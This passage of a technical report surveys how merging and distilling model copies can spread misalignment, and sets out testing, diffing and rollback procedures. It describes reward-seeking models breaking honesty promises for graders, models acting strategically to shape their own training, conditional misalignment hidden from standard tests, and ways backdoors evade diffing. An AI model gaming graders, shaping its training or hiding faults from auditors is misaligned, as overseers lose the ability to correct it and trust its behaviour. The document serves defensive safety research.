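No model trained on good advice in the same subjects gave more than one misaligned answer in 240. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues, for example, found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

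Vetter and colleagues also looked for web pages that activated the features behind the misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but it did when a language model first rewrote the material as questions and answers. Copies that learn from model-written answers may therefore be more likely to become misaligned than copies that learn from ordinary documents.

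### Why a shared change survives averaging

The evidence suggests that copies often go wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that their "toxic persona" feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever its training data. Averaging would weaken changes that differed from copy to copy, but it may not weaken a change they share.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf gave the model identical text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in the network's internal activity. Before the model had trained on any bad data, the differences in four unrelated subjects already lay largely along the same few directions. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero,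 while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, and the rate rose with the amount added.

Models trained separately on different kinds of bad advice also changed along nearly the same direction. The similarity between their changes was 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 for the control. These results come from a single model, and blocking the directions also prevented it from learning the narrow task, so blocking is not yet a way to keep new knowledge while preserving values.

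The arithmetic of averaging shows why a shared direction matters. Suppose each of 16 copies has moved 4 units in its own direction, at right angles to the others, and some have also moved 1 unit in a shared harmful direction. The table shows what remains after the owner averages the changes or adds them in full.

| Copies with the harmful change | Harmful part of the average | Other changes in the average | Harmful part of the sum | Other changes in the sum |
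|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

Averaging 16 copies almost eliminates a harmful change that only one of them has. If all 16 have it, it keeps its full length, while the other changes shrink to a quarter of theirs. Adding the changes is riskier. Ten copies that have each moved a tenth of the way in a harmful direction may all pass their safety tests, but their sum goes the whole way. TIES could make this worse because the harmful changes would agree in sign. Medians and other robust aggregators don't help, because the copies share the change.

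This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the experiments support only part of it. Nadaf measured the similarity of 0.90 in the network's activity, but merging combines weights, and different weight changes can have the same effect on activity. The closest test compared one model trained on bad data from four subjects with a merge of models trained on separate subjects. Training on the mixture caused more misalignment than the merge and the variety of the data could explain. Merging may therefore spread this kind of damage less than pooling the data would. Nadaf did not measure how misalignment grows with the number of misaligned copies in a merge.

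It is also unclear how well an owner can repair the merged model. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Nadaf tried three ways of editing the direction out of the weights after training, and the tendency remained. Further training may change the behaviour without removing its cause, so it is safer to exclude a misaligned copy than to merge it and repair the result.

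### What happens to safety when models merge

The evidence on merged models stops looking contradictory once we separate three questions: whether any copy was already misaligned, where the model learned to refuse harmful requests, and what the tests measured.

Early research concentrated on misaligned copies. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues as showing that one misaligned model can make a merged model unsafe. That study used older models and merging methods, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

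Zhe and colleagues instead merged models that were all individually aligned. Each had started from a chat model with safety training, then learned a task such as coding or mathematics. Adding specially optimised text to a harmful request could still make the merged models comply, and text developed on some merged models also worked on others built from the same chat model. The need for such text suggests that these models refused most plain requests, so a test using only those would have missed the weakness.

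Merging can also combine desired behaviours. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, trained separate models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their merging method balanced the three aims 2–5% better than training one model on mixed data, and 1–3% better than earlier merging methods. Their merge included a copy trained for each aim, unlike a merge of copies that have learned only skills.

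Safety can also decline when no copy is misaligned. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their base models, which had no instruction tuning. Higher scores are better on ToxiGen, which measures how safe the generated text is, while lower scores are better on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge.

| Share of instruction-tuned weights | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP |
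|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

With only 10% of the base weights mixed in, Gemma lost about two thirds of the safety it had gained from instruction tuning, and Qwen lost all of it. Gemma's score for following instructions fell only from 77.1% to about 76%, so an owner who tested only useful skills would have thought the merge harmless. The drop in safety is surprisingly abrupt, since raising the share of base weights from 10% to 20% made almost no further difference to Gemma. The test is therefore worth repeating with other measures of safety.

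Scores for hazardous knowledge changed by only a few points because both models already had most of that knowledge. Instruction tuning had mainly changed how they behaved. Qwen's merged models scored slightly worse than the base model on both tests, although Hu and colleagues argue that no merged model was less safe than its base. Either way, an owner who wants to preserve refusals needs to compare the merged model with the instruction-tuned one.

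These results show that it matters which model the copies start from. If that model already refuses harmful requests, merging begins with its weights, and the refusals can weaken only through what the copies learned afterwards. If the copies start from a base model and only one of five receives safety training, averaging their weights keeps a fifth of the change that training made. In the Gemma experiment, even keeping half of the change was too little to improve the ToxiGen score. Owners should therefore complete safety training before making the copies, and repeat some of it after merging if the tests show a decline.

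### Traits passed on through unrelated outputs

Distillation avoids averaging the weights, but it can still pass on a changed objective. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from a teacher by training on outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. In the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, a teacher with a preference for cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else, then train a student on the numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it chooses cats more often than it did before training. The trait can also be harmful. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports on a study in which violent tendencies passed between models although the training data never mentioned violence.

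Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the weights that the teacher and student share. For example, consider a model with two weights, a and b, whose output on number prompts is 2a + b and whose preference for cats depends only on a. The teacher and student both start with a and b at zero. Training the teacher to prefer cats then raises its a to 0.1 and its number output to 0.2.

The student trains to match that output of 0.2. With squared error (half the squared difference) and a step size of 0.1, its first step raises a by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 and b by 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02. The student now has 40% of the teacher's change in cat preference, although its training included no questions about animals. More generally, when the teacher's change is small and both models have the same start, a small step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever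 the prompts are about. If a student from another start had an output of −2a + b, the same training would lower a and reduce its preference for cats.

This argument suggests that subliminal learning requires both models to start from the same weights. In 2026, researchers disputed that claim and questioned whether the effect occurs outside LoRA.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B students with LoRA adapters of different ranks. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, the student named them 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the background instruction that precedes a conversation. When the researchers removed the prompt used in training, the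 rate at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect with full fine-tuning, in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Feng had also argued, in a reply, that it occurs at every rank with a suitable learning rate and enough data. One clear case is enough to show that the effect doesn't require LoRA. But Nief and colleagues, whose models and training were very different from those of Tang's team, showed that the effect can be weak or absent in a particular setting. Full fine-tuning may reduce the risk for some students, but an owner can't rely on it.

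**Does transfer need a shared start?** Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers, varying how the teacher and student were related. In the table, a run counts as a clear transfer if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column shows the median increase in that preference across those runs, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
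|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger when students train on sampled numbers. In on-policy distillation, however, pairs with the same start had no consistent advantage. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs tested, and in 13, a teacher from another model transmitted more than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

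One reason may be that the teacher's probabilities contain direct information about the trait even when the text does not. A teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many unrelated passages. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, students picked up much less of the preference, though some still passed between copies of the same model. Their experiments mostly used small models and harmless preferences, and in some of them the long training also damaged the students' language ability. The effect could be much larger or smaller for a large model's refusals.

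### What this means for distilling copies

Copies of one model match each other as closely as possible, so they are the worst case for students that train on a teacher's written answers. If a shared starting point were necessary, an owner could avoid the problem by choosing a student from another model family. The on-policy results suggest that this defence would not be dependable in MOPD, which uses the same kind of signal. The owner would also have to give up weight merging.

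Routing prompts to specialists doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a coding specialist became less honest during training. Even if the owner sends every question about honesty to another specialist, the student will still learn from the coding specialist's probabilities on ordinary code. No study described here has tested this in MOPD, but the number experiments suggest that dishonesty could pass to the student through those prompts.

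The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities and measured how a student's probabilities changed for 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. All these teachers and students started from the same model. An owner who knows that one copy has become too flattering should therefore also look for related faults in the student, such as a reluctance to report bad news.

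Even a mild trait in the teacher may be a significant risk. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference either at the beginning or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the end passed on much more of the bias. The risk can therefore depend on how a copy acquired a trait as well as how strongly it shows it, which is another reason to keep a record of each copy's training data.

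### Habits that reinforcement learning rewards

Copies can also develop the same unwanted trait because their training rewards it indirectly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that are correlated with reward but do not appear in the reward function. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

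change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the grader. These answers succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the average reward is 0.42. The covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and dividing it by the average reward gives about 0.043. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its success, the share that mention the grader rises by that amount in one round, from 10% to 14.3%. After ten rounds it would be about 87%, although nobody rewarded mentioning the grader. In the simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, traits correlated with reward became more common and those negatively correlated with it became rarer, as the equation predicts.

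One trait that could spread this way is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards instead of on what the developers intend. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

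A simplified example with a training run of 1,000 updates shows why. When a trick works in only one environment, each update there multiplies the odds that the model uses it by 1.02. Working out what the grader rewards works in every environment, but each update multiplies its odds by only 1.01.

| Environments in the run | Total increase in the odds of one trick | Total increase in the odds of the general strategy |
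|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 400 million times | About 21,000 times |
| 100 | 1.2 times | About 21,000 times |

With 100 environments, the general strategy's odds would end about 17 times higher than the trick's, even if they started a thousand times lower. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

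The argument suggests that how often copies synchronise could matter. A specialist that trains alone in one environment is under pressure to learn that environment's tricks. If copies in 100 environments average their updates every few steps, they are in effect one model training on varied environments, which favours the general strategy of reward-seeking. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly. Keeping specialists apart for longer would not necessarily prevent reward-seeking, because each specialist's domain may contain many environments.

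There is evidence that reward-seeking can grow during a real training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest.

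| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would have looked honest to an owner whose grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also generally grew during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

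Reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so this result doesn't show which condition matters.

The o3 experiment also suggests that pooling only facts can change how copies behave. The invented documents described what different people and graders preferred and did not tell the model to change its aims. Believing them was enough to change whether a reward-seeking model kept a promise. If one copy discovers that its grader doesn't check for a certain kind of dishonesty, sharing that discovery could make every copy less honest. Owners should therefore keep observations about graders and monitoring out of the shared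 knowledge, unless the copies need them for their work.

### Copies that reason about their own training

A model may also consider how training will change it. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model sometimes reasoned about how its actions during training would affect later models, apparently to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. The same reasoning could protect goals the developers did not want.

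In reinforcement learning, a model can influence its own training because its answers are the training data. The grader cannot reward a behaviour that the model never tries. The model can also give answers that the grader rewards while reasoning that it is doing so only to avoid being changed. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, and point out that such a model has no reason to keep satisfying graders once they can no longer affect its goals.

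Pooling would limit what one copy could achieve in this way. If one copy in 100 avoids a behaviour, the other 99 will still try it, and their updates will reinforce it if it earns a reward. But copies with the same starting point are likely to reason alike. If all 100 avoid the behaviour for the same reason, the combined update will not reinforce it, and comparing the copies will not reveal anything unusual. A copy that knows its updates will be pooled might also have more reason to act strategically, since its choices could affect every later copy as well as itself. These possibilities are inferred from how the training works, and the GLM-5.3 report did not involve pooled copies.

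Reading the copies' written reasoning will catch only some of these cases. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. An owner could adapt the method of giving two copies opposite beliefs by telling one that its updates will be pooled and the other that they will be discarded. If the two then behave differently on the same tasks, the prospect of pooling is affecting what they do.

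## Testing the combined model before it replaces the copies

A combined model can have a good average score and still have lost one copy's skill or kept another copy's fault.

### The acceptance procedure

1. Record what each copy saw and sent, including its data, prompt formats, starting weights, number of steps and update.
2. Before seeing any results, set limits on how much accuracy each domain may lose compared with its own copy, and on how far refusals and honesty may fall compared with the shared start.
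3. Test each copy alone, because a fault is easier to find before the other copies' changes dilute it.
4. Pool the copies that pass.
5. Run the same tests on the combined model, the shared start and every copy. The copies show which skills the model has lost, and the shared start shows which behaviour has changed.
6. If a test fails, leave out one copy at a time to find the source.
7. Release the model to a few users first, and keep the old weights in case it has to be withdrawn.

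### Skills, order and calibration

The owner should measure the combined model's loss and accuracy separately on each copy's domain. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two copies of a small Gemma model, one trained to refuse adversarial requests and the other to classify levels of harm. With all four merging methods, the merged model still refused 81–85% of the attacks but classified at most 12.9% of the examples correctly, a failure that testing refusals alone would have missed. The refusal copy's weights had moved further, so its changes dominated.

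Averages can also hide losses within a domain. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a question that the old model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the new one gets 820 by fixing 100 errors and making 80 new ones. The negative flip rate is then 80/800, or 10%. The owner should read those 80 answers, since they may all concern the same subject.

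The order test checks whether the copies give the same result when they are pooled before or after an update on new evidence, as external Bayesianity requires. The owner updates each copy on the evidence and pools the results, then separately pools the original copies and updates the combined model on the same evidence. In the earlier one-weight example, the prior had a mean of 0, copy A observed 2 and copy B observed 4. Suppose both copies now receive a third observation, 10, which is as precise as the others. A single model with all three observations would reach a mean of (0 + 2 + 4 + 10)/4 = 4.

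| Merging rule | Update, then merge | Merge, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative pool with the old prior | 5.2 | 4 |
| Multiplicative pool with the prior updated too | 4 | 4 |
| Plain averaging | 4.33 | 4.33 |

The first rule fails because it counts the new observation twice when the copies update first. Plain averaging passes the order test but gives the wrong answer, so the test can reveal double counting but can't show that a rule is correct. With neural networks, the order of training always makes some difference. The owner can measure that difference by repeating one run with the data shuffled differently, and worry only if the order test shows a larger one.

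A model is calibrated if the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 are true 80% of the time. Out of 500 such claims, 400 should be true, give or take 18. If only 350 are, the model is overconfident, which double counting tends to cause. Good calibration doesn't show that a model is safe. Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off between calibration and alignment in the merges with base models discussed earlier.

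### Why general safety tests can miss a fault

A model that passes the usual tests for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training, may still have it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models general questions, with and without a system prompt that told them to fill in a template and answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

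| Model and training | Questions alone | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

The questions had nothing to do with programming. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

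Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad data teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave when a prompt shares certain features with the prompts in that data. Training on harmless data can suppress the general tendency without erasing the other, probably because few of the harmless examples share those features. When a prompt does have them, the model misbehaves as broadly as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

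Merging a misaligned copy with sound ones resembles diluting bad data, and training the merged model afterwards resembles the later harmless training. Dubiński and colleagues did not test merging, so the size of the effect in merged models is unknown. They point out that someone who doesn't know what the bad data contained is unlikely to guess the right cues. The owner of the copies has an advantage because the records from step 1 contain each copy's prompt formats.

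The owner should therefore ask the refusal, honesty and general questions again in the style of each copy's training data, using its system prompts, templates, topics and tools. The tests should go beyond the exact training prompts, because in one experiment the unwanted behaviour returned both with a system prompt used in training and with prompts that gave the opposite instruction. The tests should also include long tasks with tools. Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier study in which safety training on conversations removed misalignment in conversational tests but left up to 70% of it in agentic ones.

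### How many trials are enough

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, the value that makes this chance 5%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
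| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes all 300 prompts could therefore still fail thousands of times a day. Bounding the failure rate at 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, and about 47,000 if one does. Published bounds may use a stricter formula. The two-sided interval in *Scoring What Matters* (2026) has an upper end of 1 − 0.025^(1/n) for n trials with no failures, or 1.2% for 300 trials.

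By the same arithmetic, a small test can easily miss a hidden fault. At the 0.41% rate in the last row of the coding-prompt table, 240 answers would include no misaligned ones about 37% of the time, even with the right prompt.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty answers to each of ten prompts give good evidence about those prompts but little about any others. A model may also recognise test prompts as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that a model asked to spot evaluations correctly identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations, but classified only 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations.

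Their alternative is to take real conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. When the rate of a tracked kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For those involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The estimated rates were less reliable. One was 21 times too low, and for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing had changed. An owner of several copies should replay conversations from each copy's users, because the combined model will serve all of them.

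Replay still misses very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples because it repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure.

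Showing that an agent is safe takes more evidence if the agent can retry. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a harmful task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten trials of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results put its chance of finishing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no step is easier in deployment than in the test.

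### What comparing two models can reveal

Tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. Model diffing instead looks for any systematic difference between a model before and after training. There are three main ways to do it.

One test compares the models' internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) runs the original and finetuned models on the same ordinary text, averages the difference in their activations over the first few tokens, and translates it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words include "culinary". The signal weakens when the training data is varied, and the method failed once half the data was unrelated.

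*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares outputs instead, listing the tokens whose scores rise most often on ordinary text. This worked better than comparing activations when the training data was diluted with unrelated data. It also found more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted in other models. A variant that sorts the tokens into topics separated baking from programming in a model trained on both, so it could help show which copy caused a change.

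The third approach compares weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested all three approaches on the same backdoored models. The best weight-based method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But they chose the target words in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise the right word in a list. An attacker could hide the backdoor from the other two approaches by training the model to match the original on prompts without the trigger. Reordering the network's internal units hid it from the weight-based methods, so no single method withstood both attacks.

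Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they came from the prompts, not the backdoor. An owner can run the same check by training a control copy on a suspicious copy's prompts, with answers from the model that all the copies started from.

Two further studies measured how often an AI auditor finds a problem. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an auditor ten guesses for each of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and not to admit them. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an auditor could tell eight harmful fine-tuned models from five harmless ones.

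| Study | What the auditor could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Conversation only, 50 prompts | 39% |
| | Activation differences and five prompts | 91% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation only | 35.5% |
| | The best extra tool, which continues many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Egler and colleagues | Conversation with both models | 1.4% |
| | A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
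| | Training data, both models, adapted tests and code | 56.2% |

The studies set different tasks, so their rates can't be compared. The rates from Egler and colleagues allow 1% false alarms, which was a single audit out of 100, so they could easily shift. Their auditor scored only 4.2% when it had every tool in the last row except the ability to run code. Newer models may also make better auditors. Still, in all three studies, auditors that relied on conversation alone missed most of the problems. Egler's auditor found the training data especially useful because it could learn from the data which prompts to try, such as harmful requests written in a cipher the model had learned.

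The owner should compare each copy with the original shared model before pooling, when changes are easiest to detect, and compare the combined model with the original afterwards. A clean result from any of these methods is weak evidence of safety.

### A case with four copies

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has trained copies for translation (A), accounting (B), customer support (C) and network security (D). D gained the most, with accuracy on security tasks rising from 48% to 72%. The company requires the merged model to keep at least two thirds of each copy's gain, and it allows the refusal rate for harmful requests to fall by at most one percentage point in any style of prompt.

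The company tested the individual copies with only general prompts, and D passed. The merged model keeps at least 75% of every copy's gain and also passes the general refusal test. But it fails when the same harmful requests are written in the style of D's training data, so the company makes four more merges, each without one of the copies.

| Copies in the merge | Accuracy on security tasks | Refusals, general prompts | Refusals, security-style prompts |
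|---|---|---|---|
| None (shared start) | 48% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All four | 66% | 97.4% | 84.0% |
| Without A | 66% | 97.3% | 83.6% |
| Without B | 65% | 97.5% | 84.5% |
| Without C | 66% | 97.4% | 84.2% |
| Without D | 49% | 97.9% | 96.8% |

With 2,000 prompts per test, a rate of 84% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so leaving out A, B or C makes no clear difference. Leaving out D removes the fault. Tested alone with security-style prompts, D refuses only 70% of the harmful requests.

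This comparison is fair only if the other copies keep the same coefficients. In a plain average, dropping one of four copies would raise the others' shares from 1/4 to 1/3, which could itself change the result. If two copies had the same fault, leaving out either one might not help much, and the company would have to try leaving out pairs. With distillation, each version that leaves out a copy needs a new training run, so testing the teachers first takes less compute.

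The company has four options.

The company could lower D's coefficient, but this option looks poor. D's changes raise accuracy by 18 points and lower the refusal rate by 13 points. If both effects shrink in proportion to the coefficient, the company would have to cut it to a thirteenth of its current value to meet the refusal limit, which would leave only 1.4 points of the accuracy gain. The effects may not be proportional, so the company could test a few values.

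**Excluding D** leaves a merge of A, B and C that passes every test that still applies and is ready to release, but it has almost none of D's skill.

The company can retrain D after searching its data for the cause of the fault, correcting the data, and adding harmful security requests with refusals as the answers. It should retrain from the shared starting point, because further training of the present D might only hide the fault, as it did in the experiments with insecure code.

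The company could **keep D separate behind a router**, a program that sends each request to one of several models. This preserves D's 72% accuracy, but a router that goes by subject would send harmful security requests to D, the copy most likely to comply. To reduce that risk, the company could require the merge of A, B and C to approve each request before D answers it. That merge lets through 3.2% of harmful security requests, so the two together would comply with at most 3.2%, and with about 1% if their errors were independent. The company would have to run two models, and they would refuse some legitimate requests.

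The best choice here is to release the merge of A, B and C, offer D with the extra check to a limited group of security staff, and retrain D in the meantime. The new D has to go through the whole procedure, starting with the security-style prompts that the company left out the first time.

### Keeping the old weights

The company should store the previous model, the four copies, the coefficients and the system prompts together, practise switching back, and decide in advance which failures would make it do so. If the new model first handles 1% of a million daily requests, it will answer 10,000 a day. After three days without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.01%, provided that those users are typical and the company checks every answer.

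Restoring the old weights doesn't undo what the new model has already done, and its outputs may have entered other models' training data. The company should not start new copies from the new model until the trial period is over. If it did, the copies would all inherit any fault in that model, and comparing them with it could no longer reveal the fault.
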